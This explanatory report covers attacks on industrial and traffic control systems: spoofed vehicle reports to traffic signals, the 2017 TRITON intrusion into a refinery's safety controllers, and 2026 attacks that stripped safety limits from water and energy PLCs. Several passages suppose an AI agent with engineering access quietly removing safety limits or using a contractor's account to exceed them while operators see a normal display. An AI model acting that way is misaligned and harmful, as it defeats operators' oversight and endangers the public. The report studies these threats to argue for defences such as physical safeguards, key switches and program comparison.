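The designers also tried lowering a sender's trust score after each failed check, but dropped this because noise made honest vehicles fail checks and lose trust. Their final version discards the doubtful report and leaves the sender's score alone. This seems the right choice for a traffic signal too, since ignoring one report from an honest car does very little harm, far less than wrongly revoking its certificates. The drawback is that a dishonest sender can try again without penalty.

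The checks work only on messages that arrive directly, because when another vehicle forwards a report, the receiver has no signal from the original sender to measure. False information can also spread without forwarding. If a car brakes because of a false warning, it will truthfully report that it is braking, and that report will pass every check.

A false report that is physically possible can pass every plausibility check, so a receiver may need another source to compare it with. Modern cars carry cameras and other sensors, and several cars often see the same object at once. *CATS* (2025) uses this overlap to judge which vehicles to believe. In simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, it was on average 230 times better at filtering out bad messages than the next-best method, which relied on reputation alone. Its designers accepted a trade-off to achieve this, arguing that safety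 comes first for autonomous vehicles.

While few cars are connected, a car at a signal may have no neighbour close enough to check its report, and *CATS* assumes that a car's sensors reach only 30 metres. Neighbours may also not be independent. Delivery vehicles from the same fleet run the same software, so if that software misreports, their agreement isn't evidence that the reports are true.

### Roadside sensors that the vehicle cannot write to

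I-SIG's only data on each vehicle came from that vehicle's own messages. Chen and colleagues concluded that checks based on those messages alone were unlikely to work, because a sender can make a false journey look normal. They recommended comparing the messages with data from sensors that the road authority controls. Many junctions already have detectors buried at the stop line, which could make this fairly cheap.

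Shen, Wan and colleagues, in *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control*, built such a check. Its main difficulty is range. A traffic camera detects vehicles reliably to about 100 metres, while the radio receives reports from more than 300. Within camera range, the detector simply compares the reported position with the observed one. Further out, it relies on the fact that drivers follow one another in a predictable way:

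$$x_{\text{follow}}(t+\tau) = x_{\text{lead}}(t) - d$$

The following car repeats the leading car's movements τ seconds later and d metres further back. Typical values are 1.0 to 1.7 seconds for τ and 6.0 to 9.6 metres for d. On a road with a 40 mph limit, a τ of 1.3 seconds and a d of 8 metres give a gap of about 31 metres. If the camera sees a car 90 metres from the junction, the car behind it should be about 121 metres from the junction. The detector gives each vehicle a suspicion score based on how far its reported position is from the expected one, then uses that vehicle to check the one behind it.

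Cars without radios make the calculation unreliable, because an unseen car may be in the gap. The detector therefore waits until such cars come into the camera's view and then works out where they must have been. A delay of about six seconds is usually enough, and it does little harm, since the jams in the Michigan study took about 18 minutes to build up.

As a last step, the detector removes each highly suspicious vehicle from the data and reruns the signal planner. If the plan improves greatly without the vehicle, the detector flags that vehicle. This directly tests for the flaw that Chen and colleagues had found, that a single report could have too much influence.

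In simulation, the detector caught at least 95 per cent of the false reports and raised false alarms in no more than 7 per cent of honest cases. When every vehicle was connected, it made no mistakes. Running it in real time raised the false-alarm rate by up to 5 percentage points. But Shen and colleagues tested it only on the two kinds of false report from the Michigan study, both designed to cause as much delay as possible. The detector's final step looks for that kind of harm, so it may be less sensitive to false reports meant only to shorten one vehicle's wait.

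This approach is stronger than the others because a vehicle cannot alter a roadside camera's picture just by transmitting. The advantage disappears if the cameras send their pictures over a network as open as the one Ghena and colleagues found in Michigan.

### Reading the detection rates

Recent evaluations of detectors report high scores, but mostly for accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly. USDOT (2026) summarises a project whose roadside detector achieved 92.86 per cent accuracy in real time against attacks on vehicle communications. Getting 13 out of 14 classifications right would give the same figure, so the test may have been small.

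Sedar and Kalalas (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data*, trained a detector on simulated messages with five types of false or delayed data. Its accuracy was 91 to 100 per cent when no data were missing. Real radio links lose data, and when a fifth of the values were missing at random, accuracy on the hardest type fell from 99 to 82 per cent.

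The detector did much worse against senders that adapted to it. They evaded it in 58 to 78 per cent of attempts, depending on the conditions. Its overall accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent because most messages were honest and it still classified those correctly. An older type of detector resisted these senders far better, but it had been less accurate when data were merely missing, so a road authority choosing between the two by ordinary test scores would have picked the one that was easier to fool.

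Test data can also make detectors look better than they are by including a far larger share of dishonest vehicles than a real road should have. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) provides a more realistic set of simulated messages, based on traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt, with 15 types of false data that proved harder to detect than those in an earlier set. A fifth of the vehicles in the new set are dishonest. *Online-Tuned Fuzzy Pre-Filtering with an Attention BiLSTM for Misbehavior Detection* tests shares from 10 to 50 per cent.

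The proportion of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how many vehicles are dishonest. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of dishonest vehicles and wrongly flags 7 per cent of honest ones, roughly the rates that Shen and colleagues reported. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles are dishonest, it flags 190 vehicles correctly and 56 wrongly, so about three flags in four are right. If only one of the 1,000 is dishonest, it still flags about 70 honest vehicles, and only about one flag in 75 is right.

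No authority could revoke certificates on evidence like that. A signal could still use it to ignore doubtful reports, since losing 7 per cent of honest reports would have little effect on a well-designed plan. The misbehaviour authority could wait until several junctions had independently flagged the same vehicle, but it would have to link those flags across the vehicle's changing certificates, and the SCMS is designed to make that kind of tracking difficult.

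Detection scores also don't measure what happens on the road. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) criticizes an earlier test system for measuring detection and reporting but not how vehicles moved. At a signal, one undetected false report might delay traffic by a few seconds or start a jam, depending on how the planner uses it. Limiting the influence of any single report therefore protects the junction even when detection fails.

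### Where signals use vehicle reports today

I-SIG is open source, and Chen and colleagues knew of no other design of its kind that had been fully built and tested on real roads. In 2016, USDOT awarded $45 million for trials of connected-vehicle systems at three sites. By 2018, the team's website listed I-SIG as under deployment in New York City and Tampa, Florida. These were pilot projects involving far fewer signals than the tens of thousands in the Netherlands that accept radio requests.

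Connected intersections have spread since then, but not all of them use vehicle reports to plan their signal timing. The Utah messages travel from the junction to the vehicle, and a false report cannot change the timing of a signal that only broadcasts. The number of connected intersections in a state is therefore a poor guide to how many of its signals a false report could affect. A road authority can install the broadcasting equipment first and leave vehicle reports out of its timing plans until it has sensors to check them against.

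## The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers

A petrochemical plant has a safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and valves that shuts a process down when it leaves safe limits, much as a conflict monitor guards against clashing green lights at a junction. The system's logic usually runs on programmable controllers, so anyone with access to them may be able to change it. In 2017, intruders at a refinery in Saudi Arabia put their own code into several of these controllers. A fault in the code shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion.

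### Layers of protection

Process engineers use several layers of protection to keep a vessel from bursting. Each layer acts if the ones before it have failed. The table shows a typical arrangement for a vessel that normally runs at 10 bar (the numbers are invented).

| Layer | What it does | Acts at | Chance of failure when needed | Programmable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Adjusts a valve to hold the set point | 10 bar | Fails once in 10 years | Yes |
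| Alarm and operator | Warns a person, who cuts the feed | 12 bar | 1 in 10 | The alarm is |
| Safety instrumented system | Closes a separate valve | 14 bar | 1 in 1,000 | Usually |
| Relief valve | Gas pushes a spring open and escapes to a flare | 16 bar | 1 in 100 | No |

If the layers fail independently, the expected number of bursts per year is

$$0.1 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-7}$$

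or one in ten million years. The multiplication is wrong if one fault can disable several layers. Suppose the first three share a pressure sensor and it sticks at 10 bar. The controller sees nothing to correct, no alarm sounds, the safety system stays idle, and only the relief valve is left. This is why IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, asks designers to keep the layers independent, and above all to keep the safety system separate from ordinary control.

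A shared network can undo that separation as thoroughly as a shared sensor can. An intruder who reaches the first three layers can raise the pressure, silence the alarm and disable the shutdown together. Each attempt then has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting the vessel, and would almost certainly succeed without the relief valve.

Plant owners nevertheless have reasons to connect the layers. In *A practical guide to maximizing the resilience of your EcoStruxure Triconex Safety*, Elliott describes a growing demand to integrate safety systems with control systems so that owners can update both in the same way, and writes that "the days of a safety system being an island no longer exist". Elliott is a marketing director at Schneider Electric, which makes the Triconex safety controllers used at the Saudi refinery.

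### Two shutdowns at Petro Rabigh

The refinery, on the Red Sea coast, belonged to Petro Rabigh, a joint venture of Saudi Aramco and Sumitomo Chemical. Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022) reconstructs the events from public reports. By May 2017 the intruders had entered the company's office network through a badly configured firewall. From there they reached the plant network and a workstation connected to the safety controllers. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, these controllers protected processes such as burner management and sulphur recovery, where a failure could cause an explosion or release toxic gas.

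In early June the intruders installed their software, later named TRITON or TRISIS, on one controller. Within minutes the safety system shut down part of the refinery. Specialists from Schneider Electric tested the controller on site, took it to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the plant restarted after a week. TRITON ran only in the controller's working memory, so a restart would have erased it, and the evidence may have disappeared before the controller reached the laboratory.

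The intruders kept their access for another two months. On the evening of 4 August, six infected controllers started a second emergency shutdown. E&E News reported that engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators looked beyond the controllers and noticed unexpected traffic between the office network and the plant's workstations, which led them to the malware.

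The shutdown happened because the controllers' redundant processors compare their programs, and the copies no longer matched. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in TRITON. The fail-safe state worked twice, but against flawed malware. TRITON also included a way to turn off one of the controller's checks on its own memory, and a version without the bugs might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system.

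The intruders' goal is less certain. People involved in the investigation told E&E News that the August shutdown was probably an accident and that the intruders meant to keep their access for later. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* alleges that they designed TRITON to let the refinery run unsafely while appearing normal. Such tampering is especially dangerous because the operators would have kept relying on protection they no longer had.

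The August shutdown lasted ten days, and Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000. This looks far too low for a halt of the whole complex, because E&E News reports that the company's annual sales are more than $9 billion, or roughly $250 million every ten days. It also reports that only part of the complex went offline, which may explain some of the difference.

### Signs that nobody acted on

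Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the intrusion that preceded the August shutdown and judges that the company had a good chance of noticing 14 of them. It estimates that watching for these could have allowed the company to recognise the attack in less than ten days. The estimate benefits from hindsight, because the analysts knew which signs belonged to an attack, while the plant's staff would have had to pick them out of months of ordinary activity.

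Operators saw one of the clearest signs, alarms showing that safety controllers were in the mode that accepts new programs. They dismissed these alarms, which the plant's procedures only required them to acknowledge once a day. If a controller stays in that mode for weeks, its alarm is always on and gives no warning when an intruder arrives. The monitoring worked as designed, but no one was responsible for returning the controller to its safe position.

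The June shutdown was a better opportunity to detect the tampering. The maker's specialists looked for a broken part and didn't find one. A safety system that trips for no apparent reason may be faulty, but its owner should also consider tampering and examine the workstations and network as well as the controller.

### Indictment and warning

In March 2022 the Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence ministry research institute. It charges him with conspiring to damage an energy facility and with attempting to damage one, which each carry up to 20 years in prison, and with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. No court has tested these allegations. The indictment did not name the refinery, but Hart Energy noted that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia.

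The indictment also alleges that in 2018 the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the computers of the company that owned them. The FBI's notice, issued the same day, warned that the institute was still targeting energy companies and that a similar attack could work against safety systems from other manufacturers. The notice also says that after the August shutdown the intruders returned to the Saudi company's network and searched a file server for information on how the plant had responded. An intruder may therefore be able to read recovery plans that a company keeps on the affected network.

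### What the mode switch permits

The intruders could load TRITON only onto controllers set to accept new programs. A mode switch on the front of the controller, usually turned with a key, determines this setting. Someone has to turn the switch by hand at the cabinet, so an intruder who controls every computer on the network still cannot change its position.

The positions have similar names on different products but do not always permit the same actions. The table compares Schneider's Tricon, the type used at Petro Rabigh, with Rockwell Automation's ControlLogix, a general-purpose controller. It draws on *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* by Dragos, an industrial security company, and *Change the Operation Mode* by Rockwell Automation.

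| Position | Tricon | ControlLogix |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Rejects new programs and, unless its own program briefly allows them, changes to values | Rejects program edits, new programs and firmware updates |
| Remote | Accepts changes to values but no new program | Accepts program edits, and software can change the mode |
| Program | Accepts new programs and changes to values | Stops running its program and accepts edits |
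| Stop | Halts its program | No such position |

An owner who applies one product's key-position rules to the other can make a serious mistake. The Remote position blocks new programs on a Tricon but allows them on a ControlLogix. The Program position stops the machine on a ControlLogix, so somebody will soon notice a forgotten key. But the refinery kept running with Tricons in Program, so nothing in the process itself would have prompted anyone to turn the key back.

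ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018), a US government advisory, confirms that TRITON could install itself only when the switch was set to Program. Dragos concludes that the attack would have failed if the switch had been set to Run. That is probably right for this malware, although the intruders had months to look for another method.

Sources disagree about how the switches got into Program mode. Idaho National Laboratory's case study says the intruders turned the key to Program themselves on 4 August. Dark Reading's summary of the indictment says some controllers were already in Program and the intruders chose those, and E&E News also describes controllers "left in" the mode. The second account is much more plausible because the intruders were working remotely. Investigators at first considered an insider, but that theory weakened once they found the route through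 the firewall.

### Why keys stay in the wrong position

Engineers need the key in Program or Remote while they install a controller and whenever they change its logic. Returning it to Run afterwards protects the plant, but the next small correction then requires another trip to the cabinet, which could take half a day at a pumping station an hour away. During commissioning, when changes are frequent, leaving the key in Program or Remote saves a lot of work, but engineers can easily forget to turn it back when the work ends.

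Responsibility for the switch is also unclear. Dragos found that before 2017 the engineers who maintained the controllers understood the switch, but operating staff mostly paid no attention to its position. The ControlLogix switch can confuse even technicians. If they turn it from Program to Remote, the controller stays stopped. To restart it without the engineering software, they have to turn the switch to Run first.

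Rockwell recommends leaving the switch in Run and removing the key. The FBI advises owners to audit their keys and to require a formal procedure for changing the switch position. Both measures cost far less than a new safety system, but they depend on people following them during a busy maintenance shutdown.

### When software reads the switch

A switch only opens or closes an electrical contact. Something else in a programmable controller, usually software, has to read the contact and refuse the new program. Once TRITON was running in a Tricon, the intruders could command the controller regardless of the key's position. The key switch could keep the malware out, but turning it back to Run after the malware was installed would not have restored the protection.

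On older versions of two other Schneider safety controllers, the Trident and the Tri-GP, the protection depended on software from the start. According to Elliott's list of security features, users build the key switch for these controllers from blocks of program code. A plant that never built one would lack this safeguard, and staff used to the Tricon might not realise it.

Software can also read the switch simply to report its position. Rockwell's controllers allow this, as does Schneider Electric's 140CPU65150, a general-purpose controller. Dragos recommends using the reading to alert operators when a controller leaves Run, and says the practice now ranks second in an industry list of 20 secure programming practices for PLCs. It also concedes that an intruder might disable the alarm, since its logic runs on the controller it is meant to protect. A second contact on the switch, wired to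 a separate alarm panel, would avoid that problem.

A stronger design would have the key physically disconnect the engineering workstation. The disconnection would work no matter what software the controller was running, but it would also cut off the diagnostic readings that engineers collect through the same connection. A one-way link, which the FBI recommends for programs that only need to receive data from the safety system, could supply those readings without letting commands back in.

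### Protections with no program to change

Every protection that the intruders defeated or threatened at Petro Rabigh depended at least partly on software. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has developed an approach called cyber-informed engineering that tries to remove this dependence where it matters most. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in June 2022.

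Engineers start with outcomes the owner could not accept, such as an explosion or a poisoned water supply. They assume that an intruder already controls the programmable equipment and work out whether each outcome could still happen. If it could, they look for a change to the physical design that would prevent it. A pump that cannot produce more than 15 bar will not burst a vessel built for 20, whatever command its controller sends. A water company can feed a treatment chemical from a small tank that never holds a dangerous dose. A mechanical trip can stop a turbine that spins too fast.

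The argument for such devices is close to Anderson's for the reference monitor. Nobody can reset a spring over a network, and an inspector can understand the whole mechanism. The gas also pushes directly on a relief valve, so an intruder who falsified every pressure reading in the plant would not affect it. Nor would an AI agent with full access to the engineering workstation, whatever its skill or motives, though a person on site could still block the valve.

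Cost is the most obvious objection. A relief valve needs pipework and a safe place to discharge, and an existing plant may have to shut down to install one. The expense is easier to justify to prevent a few catastrophic outcomes than to enforce every limit in a refinery.

Losing diagnostics is a subtler problem. A stuck relief valve looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it. If hidden faults occur at a rate λ and engineers test the device every T years, the average chance that it is out of order when needed is approximately

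$$P \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

With one fault per 100 years and a test every two years, P is 1 in 100, as in the earlier table. If an electronic safety system had the same fault rate but its self-tests revealed 90 per cent of faults at once, it would have a tenth as many hidden faults, and P for accidental faults would fall to about 1 in 1,000. Self-checks also exposed the intrusion at Petro Rabigh, which a spring could not have done.

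These figures leave out deliberate interference. If *a* is the probability that someone has disabled the electronic system by the time the plant needs it, the system's total probability of failure is about *a* + 0.001. The relief valve is more reliable when *a* exceeds 0.009, or roughly 1 in 110. Nobody can measure *a* with much confidence, which is a good reason to install both devices, since an intruder who disables one leaves the other working.

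Fixed limits also can't adapt to changes in how a plant runs. A plant may need one pressure limit at start-up and another in normal running, or new limits when it changes its product. A spring set for the highest of these gives weaker protection the rest of the time. Some hazards have no simple mechanical remedy. A furnace has to clear out unburnt gas before its burners light, and a relief valve can't enforce that sequence. Hard-wired relays and timers can, but changing the sequence then means rewiring a cabinet. That difficulty is part of the appeal for an owner worried about tampering, as it was with the soldered card in the conflict monitor.

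Operators at some plants can also take manual control. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors*, written with the FBI and the Department of Energy, recommends regularly testing manual controls so that critical functions can continue if the networks must go offline. Operators may have enough time to manage a reservoir that takes hours to fill, but they can't react fast enough to a pressure surge that lasts seconds.

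### Changes to standards and products

The main security requirements in IEC 61511 were already in its 2016 edition, published the year before the attack. It required owners to assess the security risks to a safety system and everything connected to it, and to design the system to withstand them. It also allowed write access only through a controlled and documented process. A refinery that left its safety controllers in Program mode would have struggled to meet the access requirement, so the weakness at Petro Rabigh was more in how the plant was run than in the standard.

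In June 2018, Schneider released version 11.3 of the Tricon, which fixed the flaw that TRITON had exploited. The company then strengthened the redesigned Tricon CX. Version 3.0 of the Trident and Tri-GP added authentication and encryption between the controller and the engineering software. But owners have to install the new equipment, and in 2022 the FBI warned that older, vulnerable Tricons were still in use.

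The switch remained important on the newer models. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009/3009X MP, 4351B/4352B/4355X TCM, and 4610X UCM (V1.1)* (2021) disclosed six more flaws, affecting versions 11.3 to 11.7, that could make a module reset, but only when the switch was in Program. A plant that kept its keys in Run was therefore protected before anyone discovered the flaws, and could wait for a planned shutdown to install the fixes.

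Rockwell's ControlLogix 5590 still has a physical switch with the same three positions. In 2026, after attacks on controllers at water and energy companies, US agencies repeated the advice to use such switches. Cyber-informed engineering is still voluntary under the national strategy, so a plant can meet its formal obligations with a safety system in which every part is programmable.

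## The 2026 attacks on American water and energy controllers

In 2026, intruders at American sites removed safety limits from the controllers that ran the equipment, whereas the intruders at Petro Rabigh had attacked a separate safety system. At one American site, the altered controller kept doing its normal job without the limits. People directed these attacks, but an AI agent trying to run a pump past its limit would have a reason to make the same kind of change, because the operators would see a working process and hear no alarm.

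### What the agencies found

The fullest account is the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory numbered AA26-097A. Six US agencies issued it on 7 April, and seven updated it on 22 July. The agencies attribute the attacks to an Iranian-affiliated group that had been disrupting programmable logic controllers (PLCs) in local government, water and wastewater, and energy since at least March. They think the group stepped up its activity in response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

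In April, the FBI and its partners had confirmed attacks only on Rockwell Automation controllers. They knew that the intruders had copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and had falsified the data on operators' screens. By July, they had added Schneider Electric and Siemens to the list of affected makers and learned that the intruders had changed or deleted parts of the programs in those files, including critical shutdown and alarm logic. Equipment could then enter an unsafe condition without any warning to operators.

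At one victim, which the FBI did not name, the intruders loaded an altered project file onto a controller. The file kept the instructions that ran the equipment but added others that overrode the safe operating limits. The agencies do not report whether the equipment ever went outside those limits, or how long the change lasted. Across the campaign, they mention operational disruption and financial loss in only "a few cases".

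In an earlier, cruder campaign that began in November 2023, a group called CyberAv3ngers, which the agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices and replaced their valid programs. Somebody is likely to notice when a controller loses its whole program, because it stops doing its job, whereas a controller that loses only its limits appears to work normally until the limits are needed.

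### Why a limit falls with the program

Suppose a PLC fills a water tank (the numbers are invented). The table lists everything that keeps the tank from overflowing.

| Safeguard | Where it is | Can a new program remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pump stops at 5.0 metres | Controller | Yes |
| Alarm sounds at 5.3 metres | Controller | Yes |
| Pump shuts down at 5.5 metres | Controller | Yes |
| Operator sees the level and stops the pump | Control room, using the controller's reading | Yes, if the reading is false |
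| Float switch cuts the pump's power at 5.7 metres | Pump's electrical circuit | No |
| Overflow pipe at 6.0 metres | Tank | No |

The first three safeguards can back each other up against an ordinary mistake. If an engineer types the wrong stopping level, the alarm and the shutdown still work. But all three are lines in one project file, and anyone who can load a new file can replace them together. The controller runs a safety limit like any other instruction, so someone with permission to adjust the normal filling level may also be able to remove the shutdown.

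The operator often knows the tank level only from the screen, and so is not an independent fourth safeguard. If the screen shows 4.8 metres while the tank overflows, the operator has no reason to intervene. A second sensor that reports by another route would expose the difference.

Keeping everything in one controller is cheaper, and engineers can adjust the limits remotely. A float switch costs little, but somebody has to visit the site to test it or change its height.

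### Lost pressure and flooding in July

A more visible wave of attacks began days after the July update. On 30 July, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote in the FBI notice *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents since 27 July. Intruders had changed passwords and network settings on two series of Rockwell controllers. The utilities could no longer monitor the connected equipment, and in some cases could not control it.

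The effects included flooding and lost pressure. Pressure in a water main keeps outside water out, so a drop can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. In an alert the same day, CISA (2026) reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States* reports that coordinated attacks hit more than 30 community systems in Minnesota. Officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

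In some cases the intruders locked the owners out by switching on password protection that the owners had not been using. Operators discover a lockout quickly, so it is less insidious than a missing limit, but the two can occur together. At least one organisation found altered programs after noticing that the logic at several of its sites did not match. A utility that regains access to a controller should therefore check its program before trusting the controller again.

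The FBI's notice does not identify the attackers. By early August, dozens of utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions allegedly involving Iranian groups (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*). Later that month, CISA gave the first federal count, saying that more than 100 internet-exposed water systems had been targeted in July. SecureWorld's headline, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026), calls these systems utilities, but one utility can own several systems. The count does not show how many systems lost service.

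The intruders most often targeted controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA warned that operators, vendors and contractors had installed some modems without documenting them, so even a well-run utility might not know its controllers were exposed. The FBI saw a related problem with outside firms that set up many customers' networks in similar ways. An intruder who finds a weakness at one customer may be able to exploit it at the others.

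### AI-generated scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August, five agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) described a campaign in which intruders used AI to write their tools. The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring software, could read and change data in Siemens controllers. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and farming, and commercial buildings. The affected models include safety controllers, the kind of equipment intruders altered at Petro Rabigh.

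The agencies judge that the intruders were probably studying these sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They report no resulting flood or shutdown, and Greig notes that they have not attributed the campaign to anyone. The campaign therefore does not prove that AI has caused physical damage or that the group behind the July attacks was responsible.

AI reduced the skill and time needed to write a working script. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that "the barrier that used to be expertise is now time". The intruders used AI as a tool in these attacks, whereas AI led an intrusion at a Mexican utility. The scripts still depended on known flaws, weak settings and reachable controllers, so closing off access to the controllers protects against these scripts as it does against those that people write.

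More recent research suggests that CyberAv3ngers has also become more capable. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises findings that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 30 November after working with Siemens. CyberAv3ngers had moved from putting slogans on operators' screens in 2023 to rewriting control logic and faking the values operators see. Its targets included the British energy sector. It did not need a previously unknown flaw, because the controllers were reachable from the internet. A week before Unit 42 published its findings, the FBI was still urging water operators to secure their controllers, according to KFBK News Radio's *FBI Warns Hackers Target U.S. Water Supply Systems* (2026).

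### What each remedy would have stopped

The table applies the agencies' main remedies to the three kinds of tampering in the 2026 attacks.

| Remedy | Limits removed from the program | Operators locked out | False display | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove direct internet exposure | Stops the route used | Stops the route used | Stops the route used | Forgotten modems, and agents already inside |
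| Broker all remote access | Stops unapproved users | Stops unapproved users | Stops unapproved users | Approved users can still do harm |
| Keep the switch in Run | Stops it | Should stop it | May not stop it | Also protects a bad program |
| Compare running logic with a trusted copy | Finds it later | No effect | Finds it only if the program is the cause | Needs a clean, current copy |
| Operate manually | Limits harm once noticed | Limits harm | Helps once somebody doubts the screen | Needs trained staff on site |

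Disconnecting controllers from the open internet would have prevented the most harm for the least money. The FBI and its partners stress that their advisory is not about a new flaw in the products. The intruders searched the internet for badly configured controllers and used the connections they found. A utility that disconnected every such controller would have closed that route, whatever software the controllers ran. The undocumented modems make it harder to find them all. Disconnection also would not stop an AI agent that already has an account inside the utility's network.

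Many utilities need some remote access, since a contractor may look after pumps across a whole county. Brokered access sends every connection through a gateway, which checks the user's identity and records the session. The gateway can require a second proof of identity even if the controller behind it is too simple to require one. In August, CISA advised organisations in every critical sector to use brokered access, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*.

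Like Anderson's reference monitor, a gateway does not check whether a request is safe, so an authorised contractor, or an agent using the contractor's account, could still remove a shutdown. The utility can reduce this risk by opening the gateway only during scheduled jobs.

Schedules also help with monitoring. ThreatRoundup reports that the intruders' traffic resembled an engineer's normal session, so a monitor that looks only for strange traffic could miss it. The NSA and its partners suggest looking for changes that have no matching work order. For example, an ordinary-looking engineering session at 3 am should raise an alarm if nobody had planned any work.

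A mode switch set to Run should have kept the altered project file off the controller at the victim the FBI did not name. The FBI also recommends Run to prevent changes to a controller's configuration, which would cover the July lockouts. Some controllers have only a software version of the switch, so their protection depends on who can change that setting. Neither a physical switch nor a software one protects a display that runs on a separate computer.

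The Federal Transit Administration's *Transit Cybersecurity Events* (2026) passed the first steps of this advice on to public transport agencies in July, including disconnection and the Run position. The FBI and its partners also want manufacturers to ship controllers with safer default settings and stop charging extra for basic security features. They hold the maker ultimately responsible for a product's security, as the Florida researchers did with traffic controllers. Safer defaults would help small utilities most, since they are the least likely to have a specialist who can change the settings.

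### Checking a program before locking it

Turning the switch to Run locks in whatever program the controller already holds. An owner who does this as soon as they hear about the attacks may preserve an intruder's changes and stop an engineer from repairing them remotely. The agencies therefore tell owners to validate the project file first. A sensible order is to disconnect the controller from the internet, check its program, restore a clean copy if necessary, and then turn the switch to Run.

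An engineer checks the program running in the controller by comparing it with a copy known to be good. The FBI and its partners recommend using the manufacturer's tools and comparing the two by eye. Their July update highlights reusable blocks of code, which an engineer writes once and uses in many places. The main program can look unchanged when a block it relies on has changed, so the comparison has to include the blocks.

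The trusted copy is often the hardest part to obtain. If a utility backed up a program after an intruder altered it, restoring that backup would bring the alteration back. The agencies advise keeping backups offline and checking them before use. Engineers also have to update the trusted copy after every approved change. Otherwise the comparison will keep showing harmless differences, and staff may learn to ignore it, much as operators at Petro Rabigh dismissed the alarms about their switches.

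The organisation that noticed mismatched logic had in effect used each of its sites as a trusted copy for checking the others. This works when several sites should run the same program, but it would miss an identical change at every site. Any comparison also relies on the controller to provide an accurate copy of what it is running. That assumption is reasonable for the altered project files of 2026, but it would be less safe against malware like TRITON, which ran in a controller's working memory.

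How much protection a comparison gives depends on why somebody removed the limit. Suppose a utility compares its programs every week, and the tank needs its emergency shutdown about once a year. A change made at a random time lasts 3.5 days on average before the next comparison. If the need for the shutdown arises by chance, the probability that it falls within that period is roughly

$$\frac{3.5}{365} \approx 0.01$$

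or 1 in 100. But an intruder who removes the shutdown and then overfills the tank does not leave the timing to chance. Nor would an agent that removed a limit because it wanted to exceed it. The tank could overflow within hours, long before the weekly comparison. An automatic check every few minutes would do better if it could also stop the pump through a circuit that the altered program does not control.

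### Running the plant by hand

The FBI found that the harm from the July attacks depended partly on whether a utility could switch to manual operation. A worker can run a pump without the controller by using a switch beside the pump and reading a gauge on the tank, provided the switch bypasses the controller. A "manual" button on a control-room screen usually sends its command through the controller, so it fails when the controller does.

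Manual operation takes a lot of work. If a tank has spare volume V and water enters faster than it leaves by a net flow Q, it overflows after

$$T = \frac{V}{Q}$$

With 400 cubic metres to spare and a net inflow of 50 cubic metres an hour, T is 8 hours. Suppose a utility visits each of 12 such tanks every 4 hours, to leave a margin, and each visit takes 45 minutes including the drive. That is 9 hours of work every 4 hours, so at least three people have to be on duty at all times. Covering 48 hours would take at least 12 shifts of 12 hours each, which may be more than a small utility can staff. This leaves out the pumps and treatment equipment, some of which need closer attention than a tank.

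Few industrial sites are confident they could operate manually for long. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS, a security training organisation, surveyed 696 people who work with industrial systems. Only 15 per cent said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central control. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent did not know. The survey covers many industries, and a water system that relies on gravity may cope better than a chemical works.

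Security chiefs were far more optimistic. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running after a complete compromise of their office IT. Of these, 62 per cent expected to run temporarily on manual controls and 38 per cent indefinitely on isolated industrial networks. The two groups answered different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other. A plant might be able to run by hand for one day but not for three. Isolation works well against an attack on office IT, but it doesn't repair a controller whose limits an intruder has already removed.

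The exercises behind this confidence often leave out the people who would do the work. Security chiefs said 83 per cent of their planning exercises required office IT security staff, but only 58 per cent required plant managers and front-line engineers and operators. Zorz cautions that fewer leaders than practitioners took part in the survey. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents also said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

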